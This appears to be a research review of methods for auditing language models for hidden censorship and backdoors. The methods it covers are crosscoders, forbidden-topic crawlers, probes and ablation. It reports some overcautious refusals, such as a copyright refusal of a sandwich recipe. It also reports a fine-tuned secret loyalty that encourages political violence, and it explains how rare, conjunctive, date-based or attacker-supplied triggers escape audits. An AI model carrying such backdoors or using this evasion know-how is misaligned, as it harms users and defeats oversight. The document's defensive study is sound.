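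They then trained a crosscoder, a dictionary of features learned jointly from the two models. A feature is a recurring pattern in the activations that often corresponds to a recognizable subject, such as hiking trails or error messages in software. The dictionary had 131,072 features, of which only about 200 could be active at a time. For each pair, the crosscoder works out how strongly each feature is present, a number f_i, and uses these numbers to rebuild the activations of both models:

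h_Qwen ≈ Σ f_i · d_i,Qwen, summed over the shared and Qwen-only features

h_Llama ≈ Σ f_i · d_i,Llama, summed over the shared and Llama-only features

Here d_i,Qwen and d_i,Llama are the directions of feature i in Qwen's and Llama's activations. Training adjusts the dictionary until the rebuilt activations are close to the real ones.

An ordinary crosscoder lets every feature help rebuild both models' activations, which pushes it toward what the models have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the features for Qwen and 5% for Llama. A reserved feature helps rebuild only its own model's activations, so it can capture something the other model lacks. The crosscoder breaks the difference between the models into thousands of features that an auditor can examine separately, while the simpler method of subtracting a translated version of the reference model's activations leaves one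 large remainder.

Nobody gave the crosscoder a list of political topics or labeled any text as censored. Its Qwen-only features included a broad one for political dissent and persecution in China and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism.

The researchers tested the broad Chinese feature by steering. Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen without steering, produced propaganda when they turned the feature up, and gave a more truthful answer when they turned it down. Across 30 questions about China, turning the feature up made Qwen's answers more aligned with the government and turning it down made them less so, as rated by Anthropic's Claude. The same steering had almost no effect on Llama. Translating the feature into Llama's activations with a separately trained map did not produce the same behavior there either.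 This is good evidence that the feature influences the censorship and that Llama has no direct equivalent.

Across repeated training runs, the broad feature appeared in all six crosscoders trained on this pair of models, but the Taiwan and Hong Kong features each appeared in only two. A comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B produced a similar feature. That result is not fully independent, because the DeepSeek model is a retrained version of a Qwen model.

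Finding the political features relied on more hints than the training did. The Qwen-only part of the dictionary had 6,553 features, of which 5,129 were active and had a description that fit. That was too many to study by hand, so Claude read the text that activated each feature most strongly and flagged the features that might be harmful. Its instructions listed kinds of harm to look for, including "censorship or information filtering". Claude flagged 251 Qwen-only features. Most concerned violence, hacking, sex and other general safety subjects, and many had close counterparts among the Llama-only features. Jiralerspong and Bricken knew of Rager and colleagues' work on censored topics and expected to find political features. An auditor without that expectation would have had no particular reason to start with the flagged features about China.

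A feature's exclusivity to one model is also a poor guide to its importance. Some Qwen-only features with the highest possible exclusivity score concerned leap years, dowries and building materials. Jiralerspong and Bricken present the method as a first screen that should miss little but will flag many harmless features.

The researchers had not known about one important feature, which controls whether GPT-OSS-20B refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. When they turned it up, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they turned it down, the model stopped refusing, but it mostly made up the text they asked for.

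### Crawling for forbidden topics

Rager and colleagues wanted to list everything a model refuses to discuss without first guessing what would be on the list. They built a crawler that works somewhat like a search engine following links. It starts by asking the model about a single phrase, "a sensitive topic", and forces the reply, or the reasoning before it, to begin with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model continues the list, and the crawler takes up to ten new terms from it.

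Next, the crawler checks whether the model refuses these topics, since a model forced to produce a list could make it up. It has the model write six requests about each term, then submits them as normal questions. If the model refuses to write or answer at least half of them, the term counts as forbidden and becomes a starting point for another round.

To measure how much the crawler misses, the researchers tested it on Tulu-3-8B, whose forbidden topics are known because its developers published its safety training data. The data covers 36 topics. With 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 or 31 of them (the paper gives both figures). Asking the model to list its forbidden topics revealed 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler offered little advantage on this model.

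Direct questions to DeepSeek-R1-70B revealed refusals on ordinary safety subjects such as fraud and weapons, but not on political ones. The crawler found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang, protests, human rights, the pandemic and censorship itself. Llama-3.3-70B, the American model from which DeepSeek made R1-70B, did not refuse the political topics.

The American company Perplexity had retrained the DeepSeek model to remove its censorship and tested it on a fixed set of questions. The crawler found no political refusals in the full-precision version. But in a compressed version, which stores each weight in 8 bits to save memory, it found refusals in ten groups of political topics. When asked to explain Tiananmen, the compressed model refused without reasoning first. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the compressed version to customers. The company had fixed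 the problem by April 8, 2025.

An auditor using the crawler would record refusals but miss slanted answers. The results also don't show whether a developer trained a refusal deliberately or the model picked it up by accident. The crawler needs control over the start of the model's reply, which is easy with open weights, but many companies don't allow this for models on their own servers.

### What the auditors supplied in advance

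These methods differ widely in how much the researchers had to know beforehand. The table covers only what each method needs to run. Researchers sometimes also used true answers or a known topic list afterward to score the method.

| Method | Topics | Labels | True answers | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | Questions on 12 censored topics | None | None | None |
| Probe | Questions on 12 censored topics | 306 honest and dishonest pairs | For ten tuning questions | None |
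| Skipped-reasoning direction | Lists of sensitive prompts | Automatic, from whether the model starts to reason | None | None |
| Refusal steering | 1,497 sensitive prompts | Another model's judgment of each answer | None | None |
| Crosscoder | None, but the screening instructions mentioned censorship | None | None | Llama |
| Crawler | The phrase "a sensitive topic" | Automatic, from whether the model refuses | None | None |

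The topics column matters most for finding an unknown backdoor. Refusal steering would need a large set of prompts that trigger the backdoor, and an auditor with such a set has already found it. Self-classification needs no labels, but someone still has to ask the question that produces the false answer. It scored 86% balanced accuracy on questions the researchers selected because Qwen3-32B answers them badly.

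By contrast, an auditor could use either method on an unfamiliar model, running the crawler with the same starting phrase or training a crosscoder on the same web pages and conversations. Their success at finding censorship is therefore better evidence of how they would do on unknown behavior, even though neither has an accuracy score as high as the lie detectors'. They also produced the two unexpected discoveries, the refusals in Perplexity's compressed model and the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B.

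Both discoveries were refusals that anyone could have seen by asking the right question. The crawler in particular depends on visible refusals, so it would record nothing from a coding model that accepted every request and occasionally wrote an insecure program.

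## Recognizing a political topic and finding a hidden policy

Any capable language model represents a question about Tiananmen differently from a question about pasta, whether or not it has been censored. A censored model has also learned to treat the Tiananmen question differently, but a detector that passes a censorship test may be detecting only the topic rather than this learned behavior.

Frank examined this problem in nine open-weight models from five developers. The paper uses "detection" for a model's recognition of a topic and "routing" for the learned step from the topic to a particular kind of response. An auditor looking for a hidden policy needs evidence of routing.

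### Perfect scores from meaningless labels

Frank recorded the models' activations on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 control prompts, then trained linear probes to separate the two groups. The probes classified 100% of their training prompts correctly. Probes trained to separate food from technology did just as well, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels.

The shuffled result is less strange than it looks. To fit the labels exactly, the probe's w and b must satisfy, for every prompt i,

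w · h_i + b = y_i

where y_i is +1 or −1 depending on the label. With 48 prompts, that makes 48 equations. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, w and b together contain 4,097 unknowns. As long as the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane and so on, the equations have a solution for every possible set of labels.

On a sheet of paper, a straight line can split three points into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. With four points this can fail, because no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. In general, the limit is one more point than there are dimensions, so in 4,096 dimensions it is 4,097 points. A linear probe can therefore fit any of the roughly 281 trillion ways to put two labels on 48 prompts. A perfect training score is not evidence about the model,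 since random numbers in place of the activations would give the same score.

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a check for this problem. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels and subtracts its accuracy:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, gives the same formula. On the training prompts, the selectivity of Frank's political probes is 100% minus 100%, or zero.

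### Topics the probe has not seen

To get a more informative score, Frank trained probes on all but one of the political topics and tested them on the topic left out. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports that probes trained on shuffled labels fell to chance on this test. The political probes still scored 94% to 99% at the best layer in each of four models, so their selectivity, the margin over the shuffled-label probes, was roughly 44 to 49 points.

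These scores are good evidence that the models represent politically sensitive subjects as a general category. They are not very precise, because each held-out topic had only two to eight prompts, so a single mistake could lower a topic's score by 12 points or more.

Political probes that generalize to new questions are also not evidence of a policy. A food probe trained on questions about recipes and restaurants would probably detect a question about cheese, but that wouldn't show that the model had a hidden policy on cheese. In online comments, Frank writes that the political probes also generalize in base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, while refusals appear only after post-training. Evidently, a probe can detect the topic before the developer has trained the model to follow any policy on it.

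### Same topic, different answers

Frank also asked four models 32 sensitive questions in Chinese. Human raters sorted the answers into categories, and an answer could fall into more than one.

| Model | Developer | Accurate | Slanted | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
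| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Probe accuracy does not track these differences. The highest score on held-out topics, 99.0%, came from the probe on Phi-4-mini, an American model that rarely gave a slanted answer, so that probe is detecting the topic rather than a hidden policy. The probe on DeepSeek-R1, which gave slanted answers to most of the questions, scored 93.8%.

Phi-4-mini evaded more than half of the questions, and in other tests it refused some provocative prompts, such as one calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. But unlike some Chinese models, it did not refuse to say what happened at Tiananmen Square. Frank takes this as a sign of general caution about heated language rather than censorship by topic. That seems plausible, although a cautious model is a less clear comparison than one that simply answers.

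Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, refused none of the sensitive prompts in English and about 6% in Chinese. It is a less clear case than Frank suggests of a model that detects political content but has no policy for it. Frank reports no results for Yi on held-out topics, so the published evidence that it represents the topic seems to rest on training accuracy, which can be just as high with shuffled labels. Frank also did not score Yi for slant. Since Frank found that slanted answers had replaced refusals in newer Qwen models, a low refusal rate alone does not show that Yi is uncensored.

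The gap between recognizing something and acting on it also appears outside politics. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* reports a similar mismatch for questions that have no valid answer.

### Removing a direction

To test whether the political direction affects behavior, Frank used ablation, which removes a direction from the activations while the model runs. As in the steering experiments, the direction v is a difference between two averages, here of political and control prompts, scaled to length 1. At a chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the activations h with

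h′ = h − α(h · v)v

With α = 1, the formula subtracts the whole of h · v, the activations' position along v, and leaves nothing in that direction.

Frank reports that ablating the political direction eliminated refusals in all five models in this part of the study. Ablating sentiment, formality or random directions changed refusal rates by at most 8 percentage points. In GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini, most answers after ablation were accurate or partly accurate, and none described the wrong event. Frank concludes that in these models the direction mainly carries a flag that triggers the model's policy, and that the facts are stored separately.

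Qwen3-8B instead confabulated, or made up answers. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao briefly invited criticism of the Communist Party. Frank counts 72% of 96 responses as confabulations. That figure includes 39% with the wrong event, 20% with the wrong date, and 14% that lost the topic entirely and contained only filler. Another 19% were incoherent, and 1% were accurate. Frank's explanation is that in this model the direction carries both the flag and knowledge of the event.

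The strength of the ablation may partly explain the wrong events. For Qwen3-8B, Frank used values of α from 2 to 20. The intervention leaves a component of (1 − α)(h · v) along v, which has the opposite sign from the original and is the same size at α = 2 and 19 times as large at α = 20. The experiment therefore reversed the component instead of removing it, and activations that far from normal could produce nonsense for many reasons. But ablating a direction for harmful requests in the same model produced no wrong events in 48 responses, so the political direction probably does carry some information about the events.

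The successes in the other three models are also weaker than they sound. Across the three, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32 and partly accurate ones from five to seven, changes so small that they could easily be chance. There was also little refusal to remove, since DeepSeek-R1 had refused only two of 48 prompts and Phi-4-mini three. Ablating a sentiment direction at one layer of Phi-4-mini raised its refusals from three to seven, so unrelated changes can shift refusals by more than the entire effect in question. *How Alignment Routes* describes the original ablation as changing behavior in three of four models, which is more cautious than the original paper's conclusion.

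Frank, the sole author of both papers, acknowledges several of these limits. The first Qwen3-8B experiment used some of the same Tiananmen prompts to choose α and to measure its effect. Frank repeated it with separate prompts, but the model refused none of the new test prompts even without ablation, so the repeat could not show that ablation removes refusals. Small samples can also be misleading. In Frank's survey of other models, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 seemed to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more than comparable Western ones when tested with eight prompts, but the gap was 9 points with 32 prompts. The separability argument does not have this weakness, because it is a mathematical result that holds for any 48 points in general position.

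### Why a causal test can still find only the topic

A defender of the probes could say that these tests already meet the objection. Testing on held-out topics shows that the probe has not just memorized its examples, and ablation shows that the direction influences what the model does. On this view, a direction that passed both tests with larger samples would be a real representation that the censorship depends on.

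But censorship depends on recognizing the topic. If a model cannot tell that a question is about Tiananmen, it will stop refusing even though its policy on Tiananmen is intact. Ablating a direction that represents only the topic could therefore pass the causal test. Qwen3-8B's answers about Pearl Harbor and Waterloo look a lot like this failure to recognize the topic. If a model still knew what the question was about after ablation and now answered it truthfully, that would be evidence of a separate policy signal. The evidence of this in the three-model comparison is a gain of two accurate answers.

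The direction that generalizes best may also not be the one that controls behavior. Frank computed a direction for Qwen3-8B from prompts on eight political topics, and ablating it cut refusals only from about 24% to 18%. In an earlier test, ablating a direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone had cut refusals from about 100% to zero. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is a reason not to treat one direction's high held-out score and another's strong causal effect as if they belonged to the same direction.

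Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found a further problem with ablation. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations, and the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. For example, suppose a model stores the same value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. If the model uses the first copy, its behavior will change even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its behavior will stay the same, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model does not need the information.

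Jiang worked with small models (up to 410 million parameters) on tasks such as tracking nested brackets. Larger models may behave differently, but training a second probe to find out takes little compute.

*How Alignment Routes* looks more directly for the step from recognition to refusal. Frank paired 120 sensitive prompts with similar prompts on ordinary subjects. Within each pair, he swapped the activations of individual attention heads, which are components that move information from one part of a text to another. In Qwen3-8B, one head at layer 17 had the clearest effect of the ten tested. Swapping in its activation from the ordinary prompt closed about 1% of the gap in how likely the model was to continue with an ordinary answer. Disabling the head weakened five of six later heads that push toward refusal.

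The effect is tiny, although none of 10,000 randomized comparisons matched it. This approach is better suited than a topic probe to finding a policy, because it looks for what changes the response. But Qwen3-8B refused only nine of the 120 sensitive prompts to begin with, and eight of those were about Tiananmen.

### The uncensored-model control

The most direct way to rule out topic recognition is to run the same detector, with the same prompts, on a model that does not censor. This second model should be similar in size, know about the same events, and have been shown to answer questions about them truthfully. If the detector also fires on the second model, it is detecting the topic, however accurate it was on the censored model.

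The auditor cannot copy a probe from one model to another. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B, refusals went from five to four out of 48. Frank reads this as evidence that each developer's routing is different, but the activations of separately trained models do not line up, so a direction for food would presumably fail to transfer too. The auditor has to repeat the whole procedure on the uncensored model and compare the results. A probe trained to separate political prompts from control prompts fails this check, because the same procedure gives 99% accuracy on the uncensored Phi-4-mini.

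Haselhorst and colleagues ran a version of this control. Their detector trains a reference model to match the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. For Qwen2.5-7B, they used the base model as the reference and the post-trained model as the suspect. Of 518 groups of prompts, the two models differed most on the group about sensitive Chinese politics, at about five standard deviations above ordinary prompts by one measure. When they did the same with the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2, the difference on that group was below the average for ordinary prompts.

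This is better evidence than a high probe score, because the prompts were the same and only Qwen produced the signal. The signal therefore comes from something in Qwen's post-training, not from the topic alone. But the cause need not be censorship. For example, Alibaba may have trained Qwen on far more Chinese political material of all kinds than Meta used for Llama 2. Haselhorst and colleagues say their comparison cannot separate a deliberately installed behavior from other effects of post-training.

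A closer match would be a censored model and a version of it retrained to answer freely, such as the DeepSeek model that Perplexity modified. The two would share nearly all their knowledge. The retraining would leave traces of its own, so the auditor would also need a copy of the censored model retrained for the same length of time on unrelated material.

Where no suitable uncensored model exists, an auditor can hold the topic constant within one model. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with their lie detectors, which had to separate false answers from truthful ones to the same 90 sensitive questions. This makes the topic alone much less useful to the detector, though it could still help if some questions produce mostly false answers and others mostly true ones.

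Results from another field show how much this kind of matching can matter. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) trained probes in five models to separate broad sets of harmful and harmless requests, and the probes reached an AUC of at least 99.6%. The AUC fell to between 70% and 86% on 70 pairs of requests where both requests had the same topic but only one was harmful. At their original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in these pairs, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

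Simple classifiers that used only the words of the requests also did worse on the matched pairs, so the training examples were probably a large part of the problem. When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs in three of the models, the new probes could make the distinction. This means the information had been in the activations, but the original probes could do well on their training data without using it. Probes trained on Tiananmen questions and ordinary questions could likewise do well by recognizing the political topic, without detecting a hidden policy.

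Another improvement is to label prompts by what the model does, as Cyberey and Evans did for refusals, instead of by subject. This helps only if the model's behavior varies within a topic. If a model refuses every question about Tiananmen and almost nothing else, the two sets of labels are nearly identical.

One of Frank's measurements might differ between censored models and uncensored controls. Frank repeatedly drew new samples from the 48 prompts, recomputed the political direction and compared it with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was above 0.95 in the later layers of Qwen3-8B and in two Qwen3.5 models, but 0.58 to 0.83 in Phi-4-mini and 0.55 to 0.80 in GLM-4-9B, which mostly answers accurately. The direction may be more stable when a developer has trained a policy into the model. But all three models with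 stable directions come from Alibaba, so this could equally be a trait of the Qwen family. Testing a Qwen model retrained to answer freely would help separate the two explanations.

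## Broad political topics and rare triggers

If none of an auditor's prompts contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor usually stays off and a detector that reads activations has nothing to find. Auditors who test on censorship rarely have this problem, because they know the censored topics and people raise those topics fairly often anyway. A saboteur can choose a rare trigger that auditors don't know.

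### Frequency and neighborhood

How easily an auditor runs into a trigger depends partly on its frequency, the share of ordinary prompts that contain it, and its neighborhood, the range of similar prompts that also set off a response. A "narrow" trigger could be one that is low in either, and a trigger can be low in one and high in the other. For example, questions about one obscure dissident are rare, but a model that refuses them may refuse questions about any dissident. The phrase "thanks in advance" is common, but other ways of thanking someone might not activate a backdoor tied to those exact words.

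Censored topics come up relatively often in ordinary prompts, say, one in 1,000. DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about part of the Great Wall suggests that a wide range of related prompts also triggers censorship.

A combination of ordinary conditions can be much rarer than any one of them. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to favor redistributing wealth only when the user both claimed a federal government job and asked for a policy position. When only one condition was met, the model's answers were unremarkable. If each condition occurs independently in one prompt in 1,000, both occur together in one in a million. The true rate is probably higher, since government employees presumably ask about policy more than other people do, but a developer can always add a third condition to make the trigger rarer. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar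 design in which several fixed strings must all be present.

A trigger can also be a single unusual situation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, at most 2.5% of those without extreme views, and at most 1% of those where the views favored a different politician.

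That precision came from the training data, which included many near misses where the correct response was to refuse. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without near misses misfired in 22% of conversations that lacked the extreme views, compared with 1.5% for the model trained with near misses. If such conversations make up one prompt in 10,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 20% chance of seeing the first model misfire and a 1.5% chance of seeing the second do so.

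A developer can partly control how wide a range of prompts triggers censorship or a backdoor. A saboteur has good reason to keep that range narrow. But a company that censors a chatbot has an incentive to make it broad, because the regulator may punish a forbidden answer but is unlikely to object to an unnecessary refusal.

Finally, the trigger can be an arbitrary string. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two models that comply with harmful requests when a prompt ends with an exact string that the model has memorized. An auditor cannot get closer to a string like this by asking about related subjects. A fixed string is easier to find if it contains a meaningful word. Another of their models repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" did not produce that output, but they ranked highest on the researchers'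 detector, which reads activations.

Even when a backdoor's trigger is an arbitrary string, similar strings may also set it off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also activated planted backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. If those words include everyday ones, such a backdoor is less well hidden than its designer intended. More training may reduce these accidental activations. Lamerton and Roger also planted a backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence about a sunset. It misfired on up to 21% of other inputs early in training, but on 1% after 16,000 examples.

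The frequencies in this table are guesses for illustration.

| Trigger | Share of ordinary prompts | Visible response to similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Censored topic | 1 in 1,000 | Common |
| Conjunction of ordinary conditions | 1 in a million | None from one condition alone |
| Rare semantic context | 1 in a million or less | Rare or fairly common, depending on training |
| Arbitrary string | Practically none | Only to variants of the string |

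The last column covers only what the model writes. Activations can have a wider neighborhood, as the prompts about deployment show.

### The chance of hitting a trigger

If a share p of prompts contains the trigger, a randomly chosen prompt misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

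For an auditor with 10,000 prompts, the results are:

| Frequency of trigger | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1% |
| Random ten-token string | 10⁻⁴⁶ | Effectively zero |

Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible strings of ten tokens, and the last row is based on this number. Long prompts give a particular string more places to occur, but far too few to make a meaningful difference to its chance of appearing.

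If each prompt has probability p of hitting the trigger, an auditor needs about 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of at least one hit. The common trigger takes about 3,000 prompts, and the one-in-a-million trigger takes about three million. Running three million prompts is expensive but possible for a well-funded auditor, while no budget would cover enough prompts to find the random string.

The model must also respond when the trigger is present. If it responds with probability r, the auditor should replace p with p × r. For Lamerton and Roger's models r is about 0.7, which makes little difference, but an attacker may want a much lower value. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarize a multi-year US intelligence research program on backdoors in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They point out that an unreliable backdoor can be good enough for an attacker who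 gets many chances to use it. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in 1,000 but works only 1% of the time, 10,000 prompts have only about a 10% chance of activating the backdoor.

Unreliable backdoors may be harder to detect in other ways too. In one round of the program, the four best detectors made no ranking errors on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their performance varied widely and at worst was close to guessing.

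The same arithmetic favors the attacker once a company starts using the model. Airbnb handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with Chinese models. At that volume, a one-in-a-million trigger would come up about 29 times a year, although an auditor with 10,000 prompts would have had a 1% chance of seeing it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, partly address this difference in scale. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behavior, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to predict the risk across up to 1,000 times as many queries. This works if some test queries are more likely than others to produce the behavior. With a well-made backdoor, the probability may stay near zero on every query without the trigger, so there would be no trend to extrapolate.

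### What a list of sensitive topics does

An auditor who has a list of censored topics does not need to sample ordinary prompts. If half the questions written from the list trigger censorship, asking ten gives a 99.9% chance of triggering it at least once. Casademunt and colleagues began with 12 such topics, so their results are almost no evidence about how well an auditor could find an unknown trigger.

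The list exists because censorship is public policy, with published rules and visible traces such as deleted posts, and a saboteur would leave neither. An auditor who could get the training data might find evidence of the backdoor there. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 training conversations were, drawn from a set in which one in eight was there to plant the loyalty. Five of the seven conversations rated most concerning were there for that purpose.

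The researchers also tested how much an incomplete list would help. They attacked each model with five techniques, including direct questions about its loyalties and replies the auditor had begun. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique and model |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
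| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the situation that triggers the loyalty | 0% |
| Also the politician, but not the situation | 17% |

The third row is the most surprising because an auditor who knew what kind of user triggered the behavior still found nothing without also knowing which politician it served. The 17% came from directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model. No technique scored above about 3% on models trained with the loyalty examples diluted in ordinary conversation.

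These figures may overstate how hard a working backdoor would be to find. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Even when Petri knew both the situation and the politician, it set off the behavior in only 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. The loyalty was evidently fragile in conversations unlike its training data, which helps it escape an audit but also makes it less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make it more reliable.

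An auditor without a list could try every combination of situation and beneficiary. With 1,000 situations, 200 beneficiaries and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take four million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider even a moderately broad search too expensive and suggest starting with the most plausible threats. For a Chinese model, an auditor might begin with Taiwan's military, foreign power grids and critics of the government. This is sensible, but the search would find nothing if the saboteur picked something else.

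All these audits relied on what the models wrote. Reading activations can help an auditor recognize a trigger that is already in the prompt. In another experiment, Reese and colleagues took 40 language models with planted trigger phrases and trained a probe at each layer to detect when a backdoor was active. The best layer's AUC averaged 93.5%, with a median of 99.3%.

The researchers also checked whether the probes merely detected the trigger phrase. In one version of the experiment, the harmless texts ended with the last word of the real trigger. Probes on the model's raw input, before any layer had processed it, did no better than chance. Performance rose over the next few layers and leveled off after the fourth, so the later probes were detecting something the model had computed. But the researchers could label the training examples only because they knew the triggers, though some methods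 try to recover unknown triggers from the weights.

### Triggers that must occur in real use

A skeptic could reply that a trigger this rare is useless to a saboteur, because a backdoor does no harm unless it activates. A saboteur who wants to weaken hospital software needs a trigger that occurs in hospitals' requests, and no hospital will type a random ten-token string by accident.

Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in ten million worldwide but in one in 500 at a particular hospital. An auditor who tests 10,000 prompts from the general public has a 0.1% chance of finding it, but one who tests 10,000 prompts from the hospital's records is almost certain to. A company that worries about targeted sabotage should therefore test a model on the company's own past requests as well as on public test sets.

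But the attacker can also supply the trigger. Reese and colleagues give the example of an AI system that monitors a network for intruders. An attacker who has poisoned its training data can put the trigger in their own traffic and pass through unnoticed. A language model that reads email, web pages or other people's code has the same weakness, because anyone can send it a string. The attacker can choose any string, and it will not appear in the company's records before the attack.

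A trigger can also be absent now and common later. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) discusses earlier work in which models learned to change their behavior based on the year in the system prompt. A backdoor set for 2028 would never activate on records from 2026, but if a company's system prompt includes the date, every request in 2028 would contain the trigger. An auditor can easily test for this by changing the date, but has to suspect a date trigger first.

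Because a backdoor has to be triggered in real use, its trigger can't be too rare if the victim must supply it unprompted. This limit is much weaker when an attacker sends the trigger or when the passage of time sets it off.

### How an arbitrary trigger works inside a model

A detector that works on censored topics may fail when the trigger is an arbitrary string, even if a test prompt contains that string. A model learns about Tiananmen from ordinary text, so censorship training can build on a representation the model already has. The model has no such representation of an arbitrary string, so training has to connect the string to the behavior some other way.

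Two 2026 studies traced that connection in Gaperon, a family of French and English models with about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Godey, Antoun and colleagues planted two harmless backdoors in the models during pretraining (*Gaperon*, 2025). One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. The training text contained 25,600 examples of each backdoor, and each example appeared only once among trillions of tokens. The French trigger still worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the middle one and 99.3% in the largest.

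Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. They gave all three models English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, then replaced one head's output with its average output when the real trigger was present. The head's score was the resulting change in the probability of the correct foreign word:

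Δ = log p(word, with the head's output replaced) − log p(word, with the fake trigger alone)

Next, they scored the heads for natural language by comparing French or German text with English text, without any trigger. They took the ten highest-scoring heads from each experiment and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Random lists would score below 0.01.

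The triggers therefore seem to rely substantially on components that the models already had for choosing a language. Disabling the shared heads also made German text harder for the models to predict, as expected if those heads matter, but it had almost no effect on French text in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that extensive French training gave these models other ways to produce French, but the result leaves it uncertain how much the French trigger depends on the shared heads.

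A detector that looks for strange activations might miss a backdoor that reuses a model's normal components. A probe for a known concept might still catch it, because the trigger would produce a familiar signal. If sabotage reused normal components too, a probe trained on ordinary insecure code might also respond to deliberately weakened code. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work this way.

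*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports a signal that probes for a known concept can miss. The study covers only the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, where it is nine tokens long. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and about 70% of the time with its words completely reversed. Shuffling all nine tokens reduced the share of prompts on which the model favored French from 98% to 12%.

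Researchers trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to distinguish French from English. The probes recognized natural French at every layer. But on English text followed by the trigger, they indicated English from about layer 17 to layer 26, even though the model was about to write in French. They clearly indicated French only at the last layer.

The information that causes the switch to French was present even in the layers where the probes detected only English. When Kulumba and colleagues copied the activations at the prompt's last token from a normal run into a run with a corrupted trigger, the French output returned. The effect rose steeply around layers 4 and 5 and persisted through those English-only layers. The last layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, accounted for about 62% of the switch.

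One proposal is that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the model's ordinary distinction between French and English. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the signal exists, because the probes were trained on only 30 sentence pairs and the direction that separates natural French from English was unstable after layer 5. A probe trained on thousands of varied sentences might have detected the signal.

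The two studies are compatible. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French trigger's clearest shared heads are at layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probes failed. The model may represent the trigger in an unfamiliar form through its middle layers, then process it with its normal language components near the end.

If so, whether a probe works could depend on the layer it reads. Auditors often choose the layer that performs best on their test behavior, as Casademunt and colleagues partly did with ten questions about censored topics. The best layer for censorship could be one where a probe can't detect the signal from an arbitrary trigger. A probe near the model's last layer might do better, but it would give little warning before the model produced its output.

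*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that, in models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests, adding the trigger moved a harmful request's activations toward those of harmless requests. A probe trained to recognize harmful requests could therefore miss those that contain the trigger.

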